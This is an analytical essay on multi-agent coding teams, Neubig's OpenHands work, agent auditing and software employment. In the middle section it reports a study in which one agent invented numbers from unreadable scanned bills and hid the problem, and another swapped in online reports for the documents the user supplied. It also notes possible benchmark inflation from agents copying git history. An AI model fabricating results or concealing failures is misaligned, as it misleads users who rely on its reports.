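| Commit0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3× | 2.3× |
| Commit0 | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8× | 2.5× |
| Commit0 | GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9× | 1.6× |

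The team scored higher every time, but the headline figures overstate its advantage. Geng's post reports gains of 14.3 points on Commit0 and 26.7 on PaperBench, and the current version of the paper reports 14.7 and 25.6. Both of the paper's figures come from MiniMax 2.5, which gained by far the most. Claude gained about six points on each test. The team was also slower in all six comparisons, although working in parallel was supposed to save time. Engineers can write code at the same time, but the manager still has to merge and test their changes one by one.

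There is a further doubt about the Commit0 result. MiniMax-M2.5 copied the most from the git history, and the paper's main text doesn't say whether the agents could see that history. If they could, it's hard to know what the 14.7 points measure. The PaperBench gain doesn't have this problem.

Geng and Neubig tested whether a single agent would do as well as a team if it could work for longer, raising its limit from 100 steps to 200. The scores hardly moved, and in two cases they fell. But on PaperBench, Claude working alone took only 67 steps on average, so it usually stopped on its own well before the first limit, and a higher one couldn't help. A stricter test would make the single agent check its work or start again until it had used as many steps as the team. The Claude team used 168 on PaperBench and 313 on Commit0.

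The experiments on team design are more convincing. When the engineers shared one copy of the code and were told to stay out of each other's files, Claude's score fell from 59.1% to 56.1% on Commit0 and from 63.3% to 55.5% on PaperBench, where it did worse than one agent alone. Commit0 comes with files and tests that suggest how to divide the work, but on PaperBench the manager has to decide how to divide it from scratch, so the engineers' work is more likely to conflict.

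On Commit0, the score rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, but fell with eight. On PaperBench, going beyond two engineers added cost but barely improved the score. The manager's choices also mattered a great deal. In one attempt at the minitorch library, the manager never assigned a file that many of the tests depended on, and the team passed 8.7% of the tests. In another, the manager assigned the file and the team passed 34.3%. The single agent passed 17.4%. Having the manager review the code in every round raised the pass rate on eight libraries from 55.1% to 60.2%, but took about 64% longer.

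Geng and Neubig recommend using a team from the start on long tasks. In their tests, trying a single agent first cost between 23% and 60% more than using the team alone and raised the score by at most 3.5 points. Their calculation includes the full cost of both attempts on every task. In practice, a user would call in the team only when the single agent had failed. Good tests make failure easy to detect, so starting with one agent may well be cheaper on tasks that have them. Geng's post ends with the milder advice to try a team once a single agent has stalled.

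These results narrow Neubig's earlier position more than they reverse it. In 2024 he objected to specialist agents that had different tools and worked in a fixed order. CAID's engineers are general agents that can all write and test code, and the manager makes a new plan for each project. The engineers also share finished code, so they depend less on summaries. His worry about lost context still applies to the manager's instructions, as the minitorch runs show. But he now has evidence for dividing long tasks with separable parts among several agents, provided each has its own copy of the code.

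More recent models may need the help less. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both built in a way for a lead agent to hand parts of a task to other agents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, alone and in teams, on Vibe Code Bench, which asks for complete web applications. Each model ran at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that anyone considering a team also consider raising a single agent's reasoning effort.

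## What automation does to software work

No matter how many agents share a task, a person still has to ask for the work and decide whether to accept it. Neubig has described how this changed his working day and named several consequences for other people who write software or want to.

### Neubig's own working day

Neubig, who was using agents five to ten times a day in December 2024, began his Latent Space talk that month by starting three of them on stage. He asked the first to chart how SWE-bench scores had risen, the second to write a script for sending emails through a service it had to read up on, and the third to add totals and pie charts to the website that tracks his agents' contributions. The first chart was ready within minutes. By the end of the talk, the website had its pie charts and the second agent had written the email script, although Neubig didn't stop to read it.

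In April 2025, Neubig said on Practical AI that his favorite way to work was programming from his phone. He told the agent what to do while he walked to work, and had a pull request to review when he got there. During the recording, he looked up the project's records and found that the OpenHands agent had made 209 commits (saved changes to the code) in three months, while the next contributor had made 142. In a half-joking post in July 2026, he wrote that OpenHands did most of the actual work while approving login prompts took up "75%" of the job.

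The problem behind the joke had come up in 2024, when a listener asked Neubig how agents should handle credentials. He liked GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which let an owner grant an agent specific rights in a specific repository. Most other services had nothing like them, and he admitted he had no general answer. If a service lacks such controls, someone has to approve access by hand.

These accounts show that an expert can hand over much of the typing on code he knows well, and that Neubig was still doing so after a year and a half. They don't show how much time he saved, because he never says how long he spends on instructions, reviews and failed attempts. The commit count is firmer evidence, but a commit can change one line or a thousand. The agent's total also includes requests from the whole team, while the 142 commits belong to one person. Neubig has a product to sell, but his complaint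 about login prompts does little to promote it.

### Checking work that is good but imperfect

Neubig asked in the 2024 talk what people should do once agents succeed 75% of the time at things they care about. He thought auditing agents that are very good but not perfect would be a big challenge, and he didn't think anybody, including his own company, had a good answer. OpenHands shows the user a short English description of each action and hides the full command unless the user opens it. Reading everything uses up much of the time saved, but users who read only the descriptions have to trust the agent's account of its own work.

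A study he co-wrote the next year gives a reason for caution about that trust. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 people with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers hired three people for each task through the freelance site Upwork and let them use any software they liked, including AI. A recorder captured their clicks, keystrokes and screenshots. A language model then turned every recording into a list of steps, so the researchers could match a person's steps with an agent's.

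People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order, but they used different tools. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even slides and logos, while people often worked in applications such as Excel and PowerPoint.

On the tasks that both people and agents completed, agents took 88.3% less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. Some of the failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a tidy spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble extracting numbers from the company reports a user had supplied and looked for reports online instead.

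The cost figures leave out checking. Suppose a person checks every result from the $2.39 agent, then redoes the half that are wrong, and each check takes a fifth as long as doing the task. On average, checking adds about $5 per task and redoing adds about $12. The total is nearly $20, so the saving falls from 90% to about 20%. The one-fifth and one-half are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the checker notices the numbers the agent invented.

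Some of the hired workers used AI. Compared with people who used none, those who gave it a single step worked 24.3% faster, and those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. This fits Neubig's concern, but the slowdown seems to come from only about three people, because about a quarter of the 48 workflows involved AI and three-quarters of the people who used it did so for single steps. The workers also chose their own methods, and Wang, Shao and colleagues suspect that those who gave AI the whole task had less expertise in it.

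The quality gap has probably narrowed since then, because newer models do much better on TheAgentCompany, which supplied some of the tasks. Better agents make fewer errors, but users still have to check for them.

### Putting the user back into the research

In the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), Wang, Yang and 11 colleagues, including Neubig, argue that researchers keep building harder tests for agents working alone while neglecting users, who struggle to explain what they want and to check what they get. As evidence, they report that agents' successful fixes on SWE-bench Verified were consistently longer than the reference fixes, which gives reviewers more to read.

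They propose measuring four things:

- task alignment, or how closely the agent's understanding of the task matches what the user meant
- steerability, or how well the agent changes course when the user steps in partway
- verifiability, or how often a person's verdict on the work agrees with the correct verdict
- adaptability, or how much the agent improves with experience

Verifiability is the share of an agent's changes that a reviewer judges correctly. If an agent makes 100 changes, 70 of them right, and a reviewer accepts those 70 plus 20 of the wrong ones, the reviewer is correct 80 times and verifiability is 80%. But if an agent is right 95 times out of 100, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking scores 95%. It would be more useful to measure how many of the bad changes reviewers catch, which is 10 out of 30 in the first example.

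The formula for adaptability has a different problem. It compares the agent's task performance before and after the agent gains experience, but doesn't measure whether the user benefits. The paper criticizes earlier work for the same omission.

There is better evidence that task alignment matters. In December 2025 Neubig gave an invited talk, *Lessons from the Trenches in Building Agents for Software Development*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to an attendee's notes, *Workshop: Deep Learning for Coding*, he described a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the issues, the kind of test he had promised a year earlier. Agents' performance dropped by about 50%, but improved significantly when they could question a simulated user.

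The position paper also questions how much tests can help. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the user has to check whether the tests capture the request. This applies to Neubig's own method for fixing bugs, in which the agent first writes a test that fails. The failure shows that the test has detected something, but someone still has to confirm that it is the bug the user reported.

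Wang, Yang and colleagues make four proposals, none of which the paper tests. They want more realistic simulated users, built from GitHub records and real sessions, because existing ones are too cooperative and too alike. They want agents to offer evidence suited to the task, such as a preview of a web page or a simulated timeline for a home-automation program. They want researchers to record how many exchanges it takes to work out what a user wants and how much effort the checking takes. They also want to study work outside software engineering, where the consequences of some mistakes can't be reversed like a bad change to code. For example, a smart home might unlock the front door at the wrong time.

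### When the agent takes the easy issues

Open-source projects usually give newcomers small, simple issues so they can learn how the code works. Neubig said on Practical AI that OpenHands had an unusual problem: its agent had already solved a lot of these issues. His team was "still working through the best way to fix that." Many people had joined successfully by building new front-end features instead, and some university researchers through longer projects.

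OpenHands is an extreme case, since its developers have strong reasons to use their own agent. But a person who fixes an easy issue learns the code and may later become a reviewer, and a project loses that benefit when an agent makes the fix instead.

Robert Brennan, the company's chief executive, explained in the same interview why those reviewers matter. In his experience, a junior engineer can use an agent to build a pretty good first version of a program, but the program then deteriorates over weeks or months. The agent can't find an existing function and writes a second one, or it keeps extending a function until it runs to thousands of lines. Brennan wants someone who knows the code to criticize every change. If he is right, projects need experienced people more than before, while losing one of the ways to train them.

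### Lawyers, chemists and a billion new developers

Neubig expected programmers to take to agents naturally because they already know how to design software. In 2024 he said the harder question was how to let lawyers and chemists do the same. He explained on Practical AI that he cares about this because he sees software as "a means to an end" and expects AI to improve people's lives mostly through the software it helps them create. His talks on coding agents include the 2024 Nobel Prizes because Geoffrey Hinton won in physics and Demis Hassabis in chemistry, both for work that involved AI.

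In that interview, Brennan hoped to bring in the "next billion developers". He added that his mother has some really cool ideas for software but shouldn't be looking after a production database, so how people run and deliver software would have to change too.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, predict that non-engineers will not take over the work. They point out that people once hoped the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would make that possible. They argue that the hard part has always been exercising good judgment and being accountable for the result, rather than learning the syntax.

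Much of this disagreement depends on what the software is for. A chemist who wants a script to process measurements can test it on a sample with a known answer. A law firm that puts clients' records online needs somebody who understands security and will still be there when the system breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are already making small, one-off programs that nobody would have paid for before. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor win their bet, Neubig's chemist can do well, as long as the programs stay small and the chemist can check them.

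Coding agents may also understand people without technical training less well. The attendee's notes from the NeurIPS workshop record a concern that models learn mostly from developers' data, while these users phrase their requests differently.

### Open frameworks and closed models

Neubig gives two reasons for making agents open. The first is that developers should shape the change themselves. On Practical AI, he said that developers could either drastically change software development together or have other people do it for them. The second reason, which he gave on Latent Space, is that agents should be affordable and shouldn't increase the "difference in the amount of power that people have." He saw open source as one way to achieve this and Duolingo as another, because its paying users in the United States subsidize free language lessons in South America.

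Even when an agent's code is free, someone has to pay for the model it uses. Neubig said in April 2025 that the best closed models were somewhat expensive, especially because an agent has to call them repeatedly. That was one reason his company had begun training its own models. Brennan said the hosted version of OpenHands ran entirely on Claude 3.7 at the time, and that the company was keeping some features for large businesses closed, such as auditing and compliance.

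Neubig predicted that open agent frameworks would never really be behind closed ones, because academics love working on them and can all build on the same code. He explicitly excluded the underlying models from this prediction.

Open frameworks have stayed close to the best systems, although "never behind" is too strong. At the end of 2024, Latent Space placed OpenHands first on the full version of SWE-bench, with 29%, but behind the commercial agents Amazon Q and devlo on SWE-bench Verified. On the 2026 web test WebArena-Pro, the open-source framework OpenCode came within two points of the best system. These comparisons also involve different models. A better test would run one model both in OpenHands and in its maker's own framework. The maker may well have trained the model to work in that framework, an advantage that volunteers can't easily copy.

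The claim may also matter less than it did, since even the SWE-bench team's 100-line framework does well with a good model. If a simple framework is enough, the result depends mostly on the model, and on the OpenHands Index the open model GLM-5.1 was well behind the closed leader. An open framework lets users inspect the tool, change it and switch models, but it doesn't give them control over the model itself, which is the most expensive part.

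### Whether there will be fewer engineers

Neubig has preferred to measure what agents can do, and in these talks, interviews and papers he does not forecast the number of programming jobs. In a Carnegie Mellon news story reposted as Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You'll Never Hire*, he says his group built TheAgentCompany after talk of agents automating jobs, to see "how well agents could function in a real work setting". He found the best agent's 24% completion rate "similar to or slightly above my expectations".

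Neubig took part in a panel discussion of the subject on December 6, 2025, at the workshop where he gave his talk. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2025) lists him with Michele Catasta of Replit, Eiso Kant of poolside, Liangchen Luo of xAI and Sida Wang of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. According to the attendee's notes, one view was that agents would not completely replace developers until AI reached general human ability or beyond. Before then, there would be more developers, who would write less code and spend more time on testing. New engineers would manage agents from their first day, but should learn the basics without AI first. It is unclear from the notes who held which view, so none of them can be attributed to Neubig.

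Narayanan and Kapoor expect the number of software engineers to grow. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something a person is accountable for. AI has sped up the writing enormously and the other two parts much less. They cite research on 100,000 GitHub developers in which agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but releases by only 30%. They also report that supervising agents leaves Simon Willison mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

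Narayanan and Kapoor cite layoff data from New York, which asks companies to tick a box when AI contributes to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 lost jobs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies fill in the form themselves and because Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which the form doesn't record. On hiring, they cite a study by Federal Reserve economists that found the number of software engineers still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI.

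The forecast therefore depends on demand. If every engineer delivers 30% more, companies can produce the same amount of software with about 23% fewer engineers, and demand has to rise by 30% to keep the number of engineers steady. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will rise by more, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. That has been the pattern since 1950, but the slower growth is a reason for doubt.

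Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, expects a much faster change. According to OODA Loop's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he hadn't written a line of code in more than six months and considered coding effectively "solved" for his kind of work. He said the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of 2026 and be replaced by something like "builder", as designers and managers produce their own code. He also thinks AI may create more jobs than it destroys, so he is predicting the end of a separate profession more than a fall in employment. Cherny, too, sells a coding agent, and his prediction that the title "could start to disappear" is too vague to check.

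Neubig is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on checking, which he expected to remain difficult even when agents became very good. He also hopes people outside the profession will build software, as Cherny expects, but in 2024 he presented this as an open question. Brennan said in April 2025 that OpenHands itself was aimed at senior engineers working on production code.
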